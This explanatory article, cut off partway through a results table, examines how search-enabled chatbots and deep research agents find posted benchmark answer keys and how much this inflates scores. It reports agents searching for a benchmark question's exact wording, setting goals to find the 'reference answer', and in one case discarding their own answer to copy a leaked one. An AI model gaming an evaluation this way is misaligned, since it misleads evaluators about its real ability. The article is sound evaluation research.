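# Do chatbots with web search gain an unfair advantage on exam benchmarks whose answers are online?

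## What is benchmark contamination, and what changes when a chatbot can search?

An exam benchmark is a fixed set of exam-style questions with an answer key that researchers and companies use to score and compare AI systems. Benchmark contamination occurs when the questions or answers appear in material that a system has learned from or can consult, so that it may gain marks without having the ability being tested. For years, the concern was that a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, might have seen the exam in the web text it was trained on. Many chatbots can now also search the web and read pages before they answer, and these search-augmented chatbots can find the exam's questions or answers during the test.

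Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks. Its test portion has 14,079 four-option questions in 57 subjects, so random guessing earns about 25%. The three smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, scored about the same as guessing, and the largest scored 43.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts in each subject would score about 89.8%.

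When the answer is a number or a short phrase, another language model often marks it. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, describes this kind of marking in tests on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard academic questions. A model extracted the final answer from each response and judged whether it matched the key. Neither way of marking takes into account how the system got its answer.

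A score on those 14,079 questions is useful because it should predict how the system will do on other questions of the same kind, including ones not yet written. That inference only works if the test questions are new to the system, so developers keep a "held-out" test set apart from the training data. A system that has seen the answer key may still be good at the subject, but its score is no longer evidence of that.

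Hendrycks and colleagues designed MMLU to measure knowledge that models pick up from their training text, so a model can fairly use medical knowledge it learned from the web, but it shouldn't have learned the test's answer key.

### Two routes to one answer

Here is an invented question in the style of a medical licensing exam. A 30-year-old woman has eaten a strict vegan diet for eight years without supplements. She has tiredness and tingling feet, and a blood test shows anaemia with enlarged red cells. Which vitamin does she most likely lack: (A) folate, (B) vitamin B12, (C) vitamin C or (D) vitamin K? The answer key lists B.

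A chatbot without search has only its trained memory, the numerical parameters that were set during training and then fixed. It may have learned from textbooks that a lack of B12 enlarges red blood cells and damages nerves, whereas a lack of folate usually spares the nerves. From that it can work out that the answer is B. Or its training text may have included this exact question with "Answer: B" underneath, in which case it can give the letter without using any medical knowledge.

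A chatbot with search has the same memory plus whatever it retrieves. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, divide web search into two operations. The system first sends a query and gets back a ranked list of addresses with short snippets of text, then opens some of those pages and extracts what looks relevant. A deep research agent, which is a chatbot with search built for long investigations, repeats this cycle over many turns and reasons about the results in between. For the question about the vegan patient, it might search for "enlarged red cells tingling feet", open a haematology reference page and reason its way to B. Or it might search for the question's wording, find a flashcard site that has the question and its answer, and copy the letter.

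All four runs earn the same mark. If the patient were instead a man who drinks heavily, eats almost no vegetables, and has the enlarged red cells but normal feeling in his feet, the best answer would be folate. A system that knew the medicine, or looked it up, could work out the new answer, but one that had only the answer key would have no basis for doing so and might well repeat B.

### Contamination before the test and during it

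Training-time contamination means that test questions or answers were in the model's training data. Search-time contamination means that the system retrieves material from the test while taking it. The second term comes from *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), which applies it when retrieved material holds clues to an answer "by virtue of being derived from the evaluation set itself". By this definition, the flashcard page in the example counts if someone copied it from the benchmark, but the haematology page doesn't, however much it helps.

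Many benchmark questions first appeared on exam-preparation sites, and a page that was online before the benchmark existed is not, strictly, derived from it. Wang and colleagues use a wider definition that also includes web content "closely overlapping with" the test. The wider definition seems better, because a page with both the question and its correct answer spoils the measurement whether the page or the benchmark came first. The worst case is when a chatbot retrieves such a page, which Wang and colleagues call explicit answer leakage.

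The two kinds of contamination differ most in their timing. Suppose a model's training data ends in January and examiners write a fresh set of questions in March. The model cannot have memorised them, unless they are old questions reworded. If the examiners then post the set with its key in April, a chatbot built on that same model can find the key in May, even though its parameters haven't changed. This happened to HLE within months. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) first described the set on 27 January 2025, and Han and colleagues found that commercial search agents were already opening copies that included the answers by that May or June.

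Later models are open to both problems, because the posted set may also enter their training data. In its results table, the HLE consortium separates models released after the set became public from earlier ones, because the later models' builders had access to the questions.

Search also makes a score less stable. A retrieved answer depends on which pages the search engine returns that day, while a memorised answer stays in the model until someone retrains it. Han and colleagues asked for several unauthorised copies of HLE to be removed or restricted, and warned that this might make their own study harder to reproduce. But searches leave a record, unlike recall from memory, and an evaluator can often turn search off. Running the same system on the same questions without search is called a closed-book run.

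On HLE, xAI's Grok 4 scored 25.4% without the web and 38.6% with it, according to figures that Wang and colleagues cite. Some of that 13-point gain may come from leaked answers, and some surely comes from ordinary research, such as reading a haematology page. Score inflation is only the gain from leaked answers, which is the reported score minus the score the system would have had without the leaked material. Subtracting the closed-book score instead counts the gain from ordinary research as inflation too.

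### The question sets

Eight sets recur in the evidence. The origins of the medical ones below follow Wang and colleagues.

| Set | Where the questions came from | Is the key public? |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Students collected them from free online sources, including practice questions for professional exams | Yes |
| MedQA | Medical board exams; the English part corresponds to the US Medical Licensing Examination | Yes |
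| MedMCQA | Entrance exams for postgraduate medical training in India | Yes |
| MedXpertQA | Medical licensing and specialty board exams, with ten options per question | Yes |
| GPQA | Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 four-option questions | Behind an access gate, but open copies have circulated |
| SimpleQA | People working for OpenAI wrote short factual questions, each with a single answer | Yes |
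| HLE | Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to a public set of 2,500 questions | Behind an access gate, but open copies have circulated; the organisers also hold back a private set |
| BrowseComp | People working for OpenAI wrote questions that demand persistent web searching | Yes, in encrypted form |

Of the eight benchmarks, only BrowseComp tests the ability to find things on the web. On the other seven, search can help, but the questions don't require it. A BrowseComp score is still misleading in the same way if the agent finds the benchmark's answer key instead of the facts behind the answers.

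GPQA and HLE are both described as resistant to web search, but it is easy to read too much into these descriptions. The "GP" in GPQA stands for "Google-proof". According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the test behind that label gave skilled people from outside the field unrestricted web access. They averaged over 30 minutes per question and got only 34% right, against 65% for specialists. GPQA Diamond, a harder selection of 198 questions, keeps only those that both expert checkers got right and most of the outsiders got wrong. Phan and colleagues likewise say that quick internet retrieval won't supply the answers to HLE questions. The HLE organisers looked for questions that a model answered correctly with search and incorrectly without it, reviewed them by hand, and removed any whose answers were easy to find.

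Such checks show that the web offered no easy way to find the answer at the time. They are weak evidence about the web after people have copied the questions and answer key onto it. Searching for a question's first sentence can then turn up the answer, even if the question was Google-proof in the sense its writers intended.

### From the first precautions to a name

Researchers recognized the danger as soon as they gave language models a way to look things up. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to use a text-only browser that could send queries to Microsoft's Bing, follow links and quote passages. Most of their questions came from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations, and one of their tests compared the model's answers with the highest-voted Reddit replies. A model that could read Reddit might have copied the reply it was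 being compared with.

Nakano and colleagues removed every search result and link that led to reddit.com or quora.com. They also blocked any page that shared a 10-gram, a run of ten consecutive words, with the question or with the reference answer if there was one. The model got an error message instead. They said this was "to prevent the model from cheating". For the vegan patient, the filter would have blocked a flashcard page with the original wording but allowed the haematology page. A thorough paraphrase would also have got past the filter. It is also weak for trivia, where the answer is often just a name and the question may be under ten words long. When they tested the system on TriviaQA, a set drawn from trivia websites, they blocked trivia websites as well.

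In the same month, *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) described RETRO, a system that looked up similar passages in a fixed database rather than on the live web. The database held about 1.75 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), drawn from the same collection as RETRO's training text. The main test was predicting the next piece of a document, so there was no answer key to find, but a copy of the test document in the database would inflate the score as an answer key would. The team deleted training documents that shared too many 13-token sequences with a test document. They also removed the test articles of one benchmark, Wikitext103, from their Wikipedia data.

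Borgeaud and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikitext103. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Their ordinary model without retrieval scored 22.96. Retrieval from Wikipedia alone lowered this to 18.97, and retrieval from the full collection lowered it to 3.92. They attributed the last score partly to their clean-up having missed some overlap with the test articles.

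They then measured the effect of the leak. They cut the test documents into chunks of up to 64 tokens and retrieved the ten nearest passages for each chunk. They defined overlap as the length of the longest stretch of text the chunk shared with any of those passages, divided by the length of the chunk, so it ranged from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the whole chunk is in the database). They then recomputed the results using only chunks below a chosen overlap. Leakage helped both kinds of model, but it helped the retrieval model more, because that model could copy the passage directly. Yet retrieval still helped on chunks that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with their nearest match, and they concluded that leakage explained only a modest part of the gain. They also tested on Wikipedia articles that people had added or heavily edited in September 2021, months after the data collection.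 They had to remove new articles that overlapped strongly with older documents, since a recent article can still contain old text.

Both teams had built the browser or the database themselves and could decide what it returned, which later evaluators mostly could not do. By 2025 search was a standard feature of commercial chatbots, and companies were reporting scores for their deep research agents on HLE, partly because benchmarks made for such agents did not yet exist. Outsiders who wanted to check those scores depended on whatever controls the vendor offered. Han and colleagues, at the AI data company Scale AI, ran most of their experiments on agents from the search company Perplexity because its interface let them block sites and filter pages by date. Those agents retrieved copies of the benchmarks for roughly 3% of the HLE questions, and the researchers named the problem "search-time contamination"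 in their August 2025 paper.

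## How does a posted answer key end up in a chatbot's reply?

A posted answer key affects a score only if a search finds it, the system reads it, and the model uses it instead of any answer it already had. These steps are easiest to follow in Tongyi DeepResearch, a deep research agent that Alibaba released in 2025 with its code and prompts. Wang and colleagues, two of whom work at the Alibaba lab that built the agent, ran most of their tests on it because it shows every query, page and reasoning step.

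### From the question to the page

The team behind the agent describes it as a loop in the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025). The model writes some reasoning, takes an action such as a web search, and gets back a result, which it reasons about before acting again. Its final action is to answer. In the team's notation,

τₜ, aₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁)

Here Hₜ₋₁ is the history of the run so far, which includes the question and all the earlier reasoning, actions and results. The model, π, uses that history to produce its next piece of reasoning, τₜ, and its next action, aₜ. Retrieved text is added to the history whether it is a fact about anaemia or an answer key, and the formula makes no distinction between the two.

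A chatbot may answer from memory without searching, in which case a posted key can't reach it during the test. According to OpenAI's current developer documentation, the model can decide from the prompt whether to use the web. If it does, it can run a query, open a page or look for a phrase within a page. OpenAI's reasoning models also refine their searches as they read.

If the model does search, what it finds depends largely on the query. A search for the vegan patient's symptoms should mostly bring up medical pages, whereas a search for the question's own wording is much more likely to bring up a copy of the question. Some agents search for the wording on purpose. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) prints excerpts from agents' runs, mostly on BrowseComp. In one excerpt, the model writes "The question is from a dataset (likely a benchmark)" in its reasoning, then searches for the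 exact wording. BrowseComp requires persistent searching, so this may happen more often there than on a medical exam.

Tongyi's search tool sends the query to Google and returns the top ten results, each with a title, an address and a snippet of text. Sometimes the snippet contains the answer. In the run Pang and colleagues describe, the search result included part of a dataset record with the answer filled in, so the agent didn't need to open any of the pages.

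When the Tongyi agent opens a page, it reads a digest instead of the full page. The agent states a goal for each page, one program converts the page to plain text, and a separate language model extracts only what is relevant to the goal. *QUEST* (2026) describes another agent with the same arrangement. The content of the digest therefore depends on how the agent words its goal. The digest of a flashcard page may well leave out the line "Answer: B" if the goal is to learn what causes enlarged red cells and nerve damage, but it may contain little else if the goal is to find the answer to the exam question. Some of the goals in Pang and colleagues' excerpts are of the second kind, including one that begins "Find the question, reference answer, and any context".

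The system's tools also have to be able to read the copy. In 2025, Han and colleagues tested agents built on Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models. The agents almost never retrieved a link to Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models. Han and colleagues suspected that some of the search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. If they were right, a software update could remove that limitation, which wouldn't stop the tools from reading copies on ordinary web pages anyway.

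The digest then enters the model's context, the text it works from when it writes its next step. Long runs can outgrow the context, so Tongyi has a mode that replaces the full history with a report the model updates as it goes. A leaked answer that gets into this report could influence the reply long after the page has dropped out of the context. The reader may never see where the answer came from. OpenAI notes that a model often consults more sources than it cites.

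### Where the copies are

The most direct source is a copy of the dataset. Anyone with access to the gated HLE and GPQA files on Hugging Face can upload an open copy, deliberately or by accident. Han and colleagues traced the leaks in their study to such re-uploads. Benchmark files often include a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find the file and remove it from training data, but uploaders had cut the string out of some of the HLE and GPQA copies. Encryption has also failed to keep BrowseComp's answers hidden. Pang and colleagues show agents opening unencrypted BrowseComp records on Hugging Face, with the answer in fields labelled "gold_answer" and "reference_answer".

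Medical questions appear on many sites unrelated to AI. The web addresses that Wang and colleagues watched for include the flashcard sites Quizlet and Cram, the document-sharing site Scribd, solved-homework sites such as CourseHero and Transtutors, and exam-preparation sites for American and Indian doctors and for dentists. People also repeat exam questions on forums and social media. Medbullets, one of the benchmarks in their study, consists of practice questions that a study site of the same name posted on Twitter between April 2022 and December 2023. People and sites post this material because students want practice questions with answers, not to leak a benchmark.

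Research papers are another source, because authors often print sample questions in them. Wang and colleagues found an article that contained questions from MedXpertQA, which helps explain how such a recent set could leak. Tongyi's agent can search both Google Scholar and the ordinary web. In one example from Pang and colleagues, an agent opened a conference paper with the stated goal of finding the "ground truth answer" to its question, and it found the answer there.

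AI evaluation also produces more copies. Pang and colleagues found agents reading old evaluation logs that held an earlier system's final answer, marked correct. Another agent found a different system's entire search record on the code-sharing site GitHub. Such a record can be more useful than an answer key because it may also contain the queries and evidence that led to the answer. One agent found its question in the data file of a different benchmark, whose makers had apparently reused the question. Han and colleagues warned that published search logs can spread test questions, but they published their own complete logs so others could check the results.

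### Three levels of leakage

Finding a page that mentions a benchmark is very different from finding the answer, and Wang and colleagues distinguish three levels.

*Benchmark metadata leakage* occurs when the search results include an address that points to the test, such as one containing the benchmark's name. For the vegan patient, this could be a Hugging Face address with "medqa" in it. The agent hasn't opened the page yet, so it has learned at most that its question comes from a test. The category can also include unrelated pages, because the address patterns that Wang and colleagues used cover all of GitHub and words as common as "test" and "question". An ordinary page about blood tests for vitamin B12 could count.

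*Question-context leakage* occurs when the agent retrieves the question's exact wording, or the specific passage it was based on, but not the answer. A homework site might show the vegan patient's case to everyone but the answer only to subscribers. Or the agent might find a published case report that the examiner adapted, though this is a borderline example because doctors read case reports as part of ordinary research.

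In *explicit answer leakage*, the worst level, the agent retrieves the question together with its correct answer, as with the flashcard page for the vegan patient. A similar question about a patient of a different age, or with different blood results, doesn't count. Wang and colleagues place this level at the stage where the agent opens a page, but it can happen earlier, as with the dataset record in the search snippet.

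One run can include all three, though most turns have no detected leak (about 7,400 of the agent's roughly 8,300 on MedQA).

### What the agent did after a leak

An agent often gives a tentative answer before it finishes searching, so Wang and colleagues checked whether Tongyi's answer was correct at the turn when a leak occurred and again one turn later. MedQA had 39 turns with explicit answer leakage. Tongyi's answer was correct at 3 of them (7.69%), and one turn later it was correct in 35 of the 39 cases (89.74%). On MedMCQA, which had 769 such turns, accuracy rose from 19.25% to 79.45%.

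These jumps are less dramatic than they look, because Wang and colleagues counted a turn as wrong if the agent gave no answer. Guessing among MedQA's four options would get about 25% right, so a figure of 7.69% almost certainly means that the agent mostly hadn't committed to an answer yet. With search switched off, the same agent got 89.00% of all MedQA questions right, about the same as just after a leak, so it might have got many of the leaked questions right anyway. But these may have been harder questions than average, because an agent that is confident of an answer has less reason to keep searching. The jumps are good evidence that the agent adopts a leaked answer almost immediately, but they don't show how many marks it gained by doing so.

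The two weaker levels of leakage did not consistently raise accuracy. After benchmark metadata leakage, accuracy fell on all six sets, for instance from 48.44% to 30.94% on MedQA and from 27.71% to 16.62% on MedMCQA. This is probably because the agent, after seeing a web address, went on to open pages and gave no answer at the next turn, which counted as wrong.

After question-context leakage, accuracy rose on four sets but stayed below 50%. It went from 4.55% to 22.73% on MedQA and from 18.52% to 48.15% on the medical part of MMLU. It stayed at zero on MedXpertQA and HLE, though the two sets had only seven such turns combined. These gains are hard to interpret too, since an agent may settle on an answer as a run goes on whether or not it has seen a leak. But they are far smaller than the gains after explicit answer leakage, as expected, since the agent already had the question.

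### How quickly a correct answer followed

Wang and colleagues also measured how soon the agent reached a correct answer after each kind of leak. They reported this as a hazard ratio, a statistic from medical research that is often used to compare death rates between two groups of patients over time. Here they used it to compare how quickly the agent reached correct answers.

The hazard at turn 6 is the chance that a run with no correct answer before that turn produces one then. The hazard ratio is the hazard after a leak divided by the hazard without one. If 10 out of 100 such runs without a leak would reach a correct answer at turn 6, a hazard ratio of 2 means about 20 out of 100 runs with a leak would. A ratio of 1 means the leak makes no difference, and a ratio below 1 means correct answers come more slowly after it.

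The calculation uses a Cox proportional hazards model:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + β₃x₃(t))

h₀(t) is the hazard at turn t before any leak. Each x stands for one level of leakage and switches from 0 to 1 once that level has occurred in the run. The hazard ratio for each level is exp(β), using that level's β. Because the equation includes all three levels, the ratio for explicit answer leakage is adjusted for the other two.

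The table gives the results for explicit answer leakage. The 95% interval is roughly the range of hazard ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

| Set | Turns with a leaked answer | Correct at that turn | Correct one turn later | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 769 | 19.25% | 79.45% | 2.27 (2.03–2.53) |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 56 | 17.86% | 82.14% | 2.21 (1.54–3.18) |
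| MedQA | 39 | 7.69% | 89.74% | 4.21 (2.89–6.13) |
| MedXpertQA | 25 | 8% | 48% | 2.49 (1.53–4.05) |
| Medbullets | 10 | 0% | 80% | 2.20 (0.99–4.86) |
| HLE, 149 biology and chemistry questions | 5 | 20% | 100% | 8.92 (2.46–32.35) |

The hazard ratios range from 2.20 to 8.92, but the highest deserves little weight because it comes from five turns in three HLE questions, and the data are compatible with ratios as low as 2.5 or as high as 32. The Medbullets interval barely includes 1, so those data don't quite rule out that the leak had no effect. The MedMCQA figure is by far the most precise, and it suggests that a leaked answer slightly more than doubles the chance of reaching a correct answer at any given turn.

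For benchmark metadata leakage, the ratio was below 1 on five of the six sets, and as low as 0.45 on MMLU. For question-context leakage, it was 0.64 on MedQA and 0.72 on MedMCQA, with no clear effect on the other four. These low ratios may only reflect how hard the questions were, since an agent searches longer on hard questions and has more chances to run into a page connected with the test. They therefore don't show that the leaks do harm. The same bias should also lower the ratios for explicit answer leakage, which makes it more convincing that those are all above 2. Other biases could raise the ratios. For example, widely copied questions may be on well-known topics that are easier to research.

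Question-context leakage seems to matter as a step towards the answer. On four of the sets, once the agent had found the question's wording, it was between 2.50 and 6.74 times as likely to find the answer at a given later turn. On HLE the ratio was 2.12, but the interval ran from 0.35 to 12.98. Wang and colleagues gave no figure for MedXpertQA, where the agent found the wording without the answer only once.

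### When the options are in a different order

An agent can find a page with the right question and answer and still answer incorrectly, because the page may list the options in a different order from the benchmark. Suppose a flashcard site lists the vegan patient's options as (A) vitamin B12 and (B) folate, with "Answer: A". If A is folate in the benchmark, an agent that copies the letter gets the question wrong. To get it right, the agent has to match the words "vitamin B12" to the benchmark's options.

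Wang and colleagues report that shuffled options can mislead the agent at first, and that it may correct itself after another turn or two. They use this to explain why accuracy on Medbullets was 80% just after a leak but about 89% by the end of the run. Those percentages are too weak to support the explanation, because they correspond to eight of ten leaks and eight of nine questions. One question must therefore have leaked twice, and counting it twice could account for the whole gap. They also cite an individual run in which the agent found its answer on the homework-help site Chegg, which is better evidence.

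### Two systems that dropped their own answers

Tongyi's agent was working through a MedQA question when it retrieved a Chegg page that included the correct answer. According to Wang and colleagues, it then abandoned its original reasoning and adopted the page's answer. This may not have gained it a mark, though, because the agent does well on MedQA without the web.

In the other, clearer case, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research had worked out an answer to an HLE question when it found an open copy of HLE that a third party had uploaded to Hugging Face. It compared the two answers and chose the dataset's. Its own answer was wrong, so copying earned it a mark it would otherwise have missed. Han and colleagues blacked out the reasoning and the answer when they published the example, to avoid leaking the question further. They found other logs in which the agent wrote that it had taken the answer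 from a dataset.

An agent can find an answer key without benefiting from it. The agent that recognised its question as part of a benchmark and searched for the exact wording had already found the same answer in independent sources. Another agent found a GitHub discussion in which someone had corrected the spelling of a BrowseComp answer. It repeated the correction in its reasoning, but its final answer was marked wrong, and the log excerpt doesn't show why. Pang and colleagues conclude that access to an answer does not by itself show that the answer changed the reply.

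The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a 2026 study which suggests that, on established benchmarks such as BrowseComp, leading agents mostly use the web to confirm answers they already have. If they do the same on exam questions, many of the answer keys they find won't raise their scores, because they would have answered correctly anyway.

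## How often do chatbots find posted answers, and how much do their scores rise?

Since a leaked answer earns an extra mark only where the chatbot would otherwise have been wrong, the effect on the whole score depends on how many questions leak and on how much the leak helps with them:

inflation = leaked share × (accuracy with the leak − accuracy without it)

The leaked share is the fraction of the test's questions for which the chatbot retrieved the answer, and both accuracies cover only those questions. Suppose the chatbot retrieves the answers to 10 questions out of 100. If it gets 9 of those 10 right, and would have got 6 right without the leak, the inflation is 10% × 30 points, or 3 points on the whole test. If it would have got 9 right anyway, the inflation is zero.

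An evaluator who has the search logs can count the questions for which the chatbot found posted answers and grade its responses to them. It is harder to estimate how many of those questions the chatbot would have answered correctly without finding the answers, and this causes most of the uncertainty in estimates of how much scores rise.

### Many posted answers go unfound

In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a benchmark is on the web. They took up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, searched Google for each question and its correct answer together, and had GPT-5 judge whether the question appeared word for word or nearly so in the results. GPT-5 flagged 45% of the MMLU questions and 47% of those in TruthfulQA, a set about popular misconceptions, but none in HellaSwag, whose questions were generated by a model. Questions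 from real exams turned up most often, many of them on flashcard and tutoring sites.

These shares are probably too low. Annotators searched for 229 of the questions by hand on four search engines, and the automatic check agreed with them 71% of the time. When it flagged a question, it was right 86% of the time, so most of its mistakes were copies it missed.

Yet in Wang and colleagues' tests, Tongyi's agent retrieved the answers to only 8% of the medical MMLU questions. The two percentages cover different selections of MMLU, so we can't conclude that agents find about a fifth of the posted answers. Some gap is still to be expected, because Balepur and colleagues put the correct answer into the query, which an agent can't do, and searched for the question itself, whereas an agent often searches for the underlying medicine. Some of the pages they flagged may also show the question without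 its answer.

Results also depend on the search engine. When Balepur and colleagues replaced Google with Brave's search service and kept the same judge, agreement with the human annotators fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Two chatbots that send identical queries to different engines may therefore retrieve different amounts of the answer key.

### Perplexity's agents and the Hugging Face copies

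The study by Han and colleagues is still the most complete experiment on general academic benchmarks. They ran three Perplexity agents (Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research) on HLE, SimpleQA and GPQA between mid-May and mid-June 2025, with default settings and the same prompts that evaluators give to models without search. They counted the questions for which an agent had retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face.

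| Benchmark | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 84 of 2,500 (3.36%) | 86 of 2,497 (3.44%) | 80 of 2,379 (3.36%) |
| SimpleQA | 52 of 4,326 (1.20%) | 48 of 4,326 (1.11%) | 43 of 4,326 (0.99%) |
| GPQA (attempts) | 42 of 1,792 (2.34%) | 34 of 1,792 (1.90%) | 74 of 1,781 (4.15%) |

The totals differ slightly within a row because some runs failed, including 121 of Sonar Deep Research's runs on HLE. The GPQA row counts attempts because the team ran each of the 448 questions four times, so Sonar Deep Research's 74 leaked attempts could come from as few as 19 questions.

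The team marked a question as leaked if any retrieved address contained both "huggingface" and a short string for the benchmark, which for HLE was "hle". This rule could produce false matches, such as a Hugging Face address with the word "athlete" in it. It would also miss a copy on a personal blog, or one whose uploader had given it an unrelated name. As printed, the rule is case-sensitive, so it would miss an address with "HLE" in capitals unless the team had already converted the addresses to lower case.

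A matching address also doesn't prove that the agent saw the row with its own question. In Wang and colleagues' terms, the rule detects benchmark metadata leakage, but the answer may not have leaked. In some logs, the agent does take the dataset's answer, but the count covers every match. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their rule misses leaks outside a narrow range of Hugging Face pages. So "about 3%" is a fair estimate of how often the copies on one website appeared in one company's search results in early summer 2025, but not of how often chatbots in general find leaked answers.

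Other studies use different measures. Pang and colleagues, for instance, report the percentage of runs in which an agent tried to reach benchmark material, whether or not it found an answer there.

### Leaked questions against clean ones

One way to measure the effect is to compare an agent's accuracy on the leaked questions with its accuracy on the rest. On HLE, Sonar Pro scored over 10 points higher on the leaked questions, and Sonar Deep Research about 20 points higher. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro got every leaked question right, about 7 points better than on the others, though Han and colleagues say the difference isn't statistically significant. Sonar Deep Research scored only 1.3 points higher on the leaked SimpleQA questions. On GPQA, the agents did no better on leaked attempts, and sometimes slightly worse.

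Luo and Peng (2026) point out in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* that this comparison can mislead because leaked questions may be harder or easier than the others. Suppose an agent searches longest on hard questions and so finds more copies of them online. Without those copies, it would get 40% of the leaked questions and 60% of the others right. If the copies raise its score on the leaked questions to 60%, both groups score the same and the comparison shows no effect, even though the leak raised accuracy on those questions by 20 points.

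The bias can also go the other way if the widely copied questions are easier. Balepur and colleagues found that ten models averaged 85% on the MMLU questions their check found online and 75% on the rest. They describe no search tool in that test, so the models were presumably answering from memory. The 10-point gap could then reflect memorised answers or easier questions, but not searching. The gap was reversed on some other benchmarks, such as a set of SAT mathematics questions, where the models scored 74% on the posted questions and 79% on the others.

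### The same questions with Hugging Face blocked

Han and colleagues reran the leaked questions with every Hugging Face address blocked, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Because both runs used the same questions, differences in difficulty can't explain the drop.

The rerun also explained the odd result on GPQA. Sonar Deep Research had scored no better on its leaked GPQA attempts than on its clean ones, but its accuracy on the leaked questions fell when it had to answer them without access to Hugging Face. Those questions were apparently harder for it, and the leaked answers had hidden the difference.

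The "15%" almost certainly means percentage points, because Han and colleagues label their chart's axis "Accuracy Difference (%)" and elsewhere use the percent sign for a plain difference between two accuracies. A relative fall of 15% would be a smaller loss. For example, accuracy that started at 40% would drop only 6 points, to 34%.

With that figure, the formula gives the inflation of the whole HLE score:

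3.4% × 15 points ≈ 0.5 point

Fifteen percent of Sonar Pro's 84 leaked questions is about 13 answers on a test of 2,500 questions. This estimate is rough because the 15-point figure summarises several agents and benchmarks. If the loss on HLE were 20 points, its score would be inflated by about 0.7 point. On SimpleQA, where about 1% of questions leaked, a 15-point effect would add less than 0.2 point.

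Half a point matters little except between two systems that are almost tied at the top of a ranking. Han and colleagues argue that 3% may be decisive on HLE, noting that OpenAI's o3 beat its smaller o4-mini by only 2.2 points. This comparison makes the leak sound larger than it was, because 3% is the share of questions affected, not the number of points gained.

The 15% figure is also easy to misread. NIST, the US government's standards institute, wrote in November 2025 that blocking Hugging Face "decreased model's performance by about 15%", without adding that this applied only to the leaked questions. Readers would likely take this as the fall in the overall score, but it is about thirty times the overall fall for HLE. Han and colleagues limit the figure to the contaminated subset in their own summary. In the abstract of the later workshop version, they omit the number and say only that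 accuracy on that subset fell.

Luo and Peng observe that blocking a site changes the rest of the search as well as removing the leaked page. An agent that can't open Hugging Face may find the same answer on another site, which makes the measured drop too small. It may also lose a Hugging Face page that would have helped it legitimately, which makes the drop too large. Agents also vary from run to run, and with about 80 leaked HLE questions per agent, a few lucky answers move the result by several points. A second run without the block would show how much of the difference is due to chance. Even so, rerunning the same questions with the site blocked gives much better evidence than comparing two different groups of questions.

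### Search off, one site only, and old pages only

Han and colleagues then ran the full benchmarks under several restrictions to see how much of the benefit of search could come from leaks. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell sharply with search off. Search roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's HLE score and more than doubled its SimpleQA score. Blocking only Hugging Face also lowered scores on both benchmarks, but by far less, as expected since the copies turned up for so few questions.

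They conclude that much of the useful evidence, "and thus potential" contamination, lies on other websites. The claim about useful evidence follows from the results, but the claim about contamination is weaker, because an encyclopedia article that supplies a fact for a SimpleQA question is useful evidence without being contamination. There may have been leaks on other sites, but the results don't show how many.

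In another run, the agents could search only Hugging Face, to estimate the most that copies of the benchmark there could contribute. They scored well below agents that could read ordinary web pages from before the benchmark's release. Hugging Face holds the complete answer key, so an agent that reliably found the answers there would probably score close to 100%. Evidently these agents rarely found the right row of the right dataset.

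The last restriction was a date filter, which let the agents search the whole web but only for pages from before the day of the benchmark's release. The questions shouldn't require later pages, and no copy of the benchmark can predate it, so the filter should remove most leaks without hindering ordinary research. Scores stayed well above those with search off, which is good evidence that ordinary research accounts for a large part of the gain. But they were lower than with unrestricted search on HLE and SimpleQA, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on HLE.

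Some of that remaining difference may come from leaks on pages that appeared after the release, and some from new pages that are just informative, such as a recent review article. The filter was also imperfect, because it relied on each page's recorded date, and Perplexity's team told the researchers that pages without one might slip through. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports a similar problem with Google and DuckDuckGo. In that study, which used questions from Metaculus, a site where people forecast future events, later information got past both engines' date filters. If Perplexity's filter failed in the same way, the filtered run still included some leaks. The effect of leaks could therefore be larger or smaller than the difference between the two runs.

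GPQA scores hardly changed under any of these restrictions. Han and colleagues say this is because the models could already solve most of the questions without the web, so neither research nor a leaked answer key could help much. This is consistent with Sonar Deep Research's loss on its leaked attempts. Those were about 4% of its attempts, so even a 15-point loss on them would change the overall score by only about 0.6 points, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

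### Six medical benchmarks

Wang and colleagues looked for leaks on any website and used a language model to check whether a retrieved page contained both the question and its answer. Hand checks suggested that about one in twenty of the leaks the model flagged on MedQA was a false alarm, and that it missed about one in six leaks on Medbullets. The researchers ran Tongyi's agent on 6,803 questions with and without search.

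The last column of the table applies the inflation formula to their counts. It assumes that, without the leak, the agent would have scored the same on the leaked questions as it did on the whole set with search off.

| Set | Search off | Search on | Questions with a leaked answer | Correct among those | Estimated inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 507 of 2,089 (24%) | 94.9% | 5.4 points |
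| MMLU, medical subjects | 92.0% | 94.9% | 42 of 544 (8%) | 97.6% | 0.4 point |
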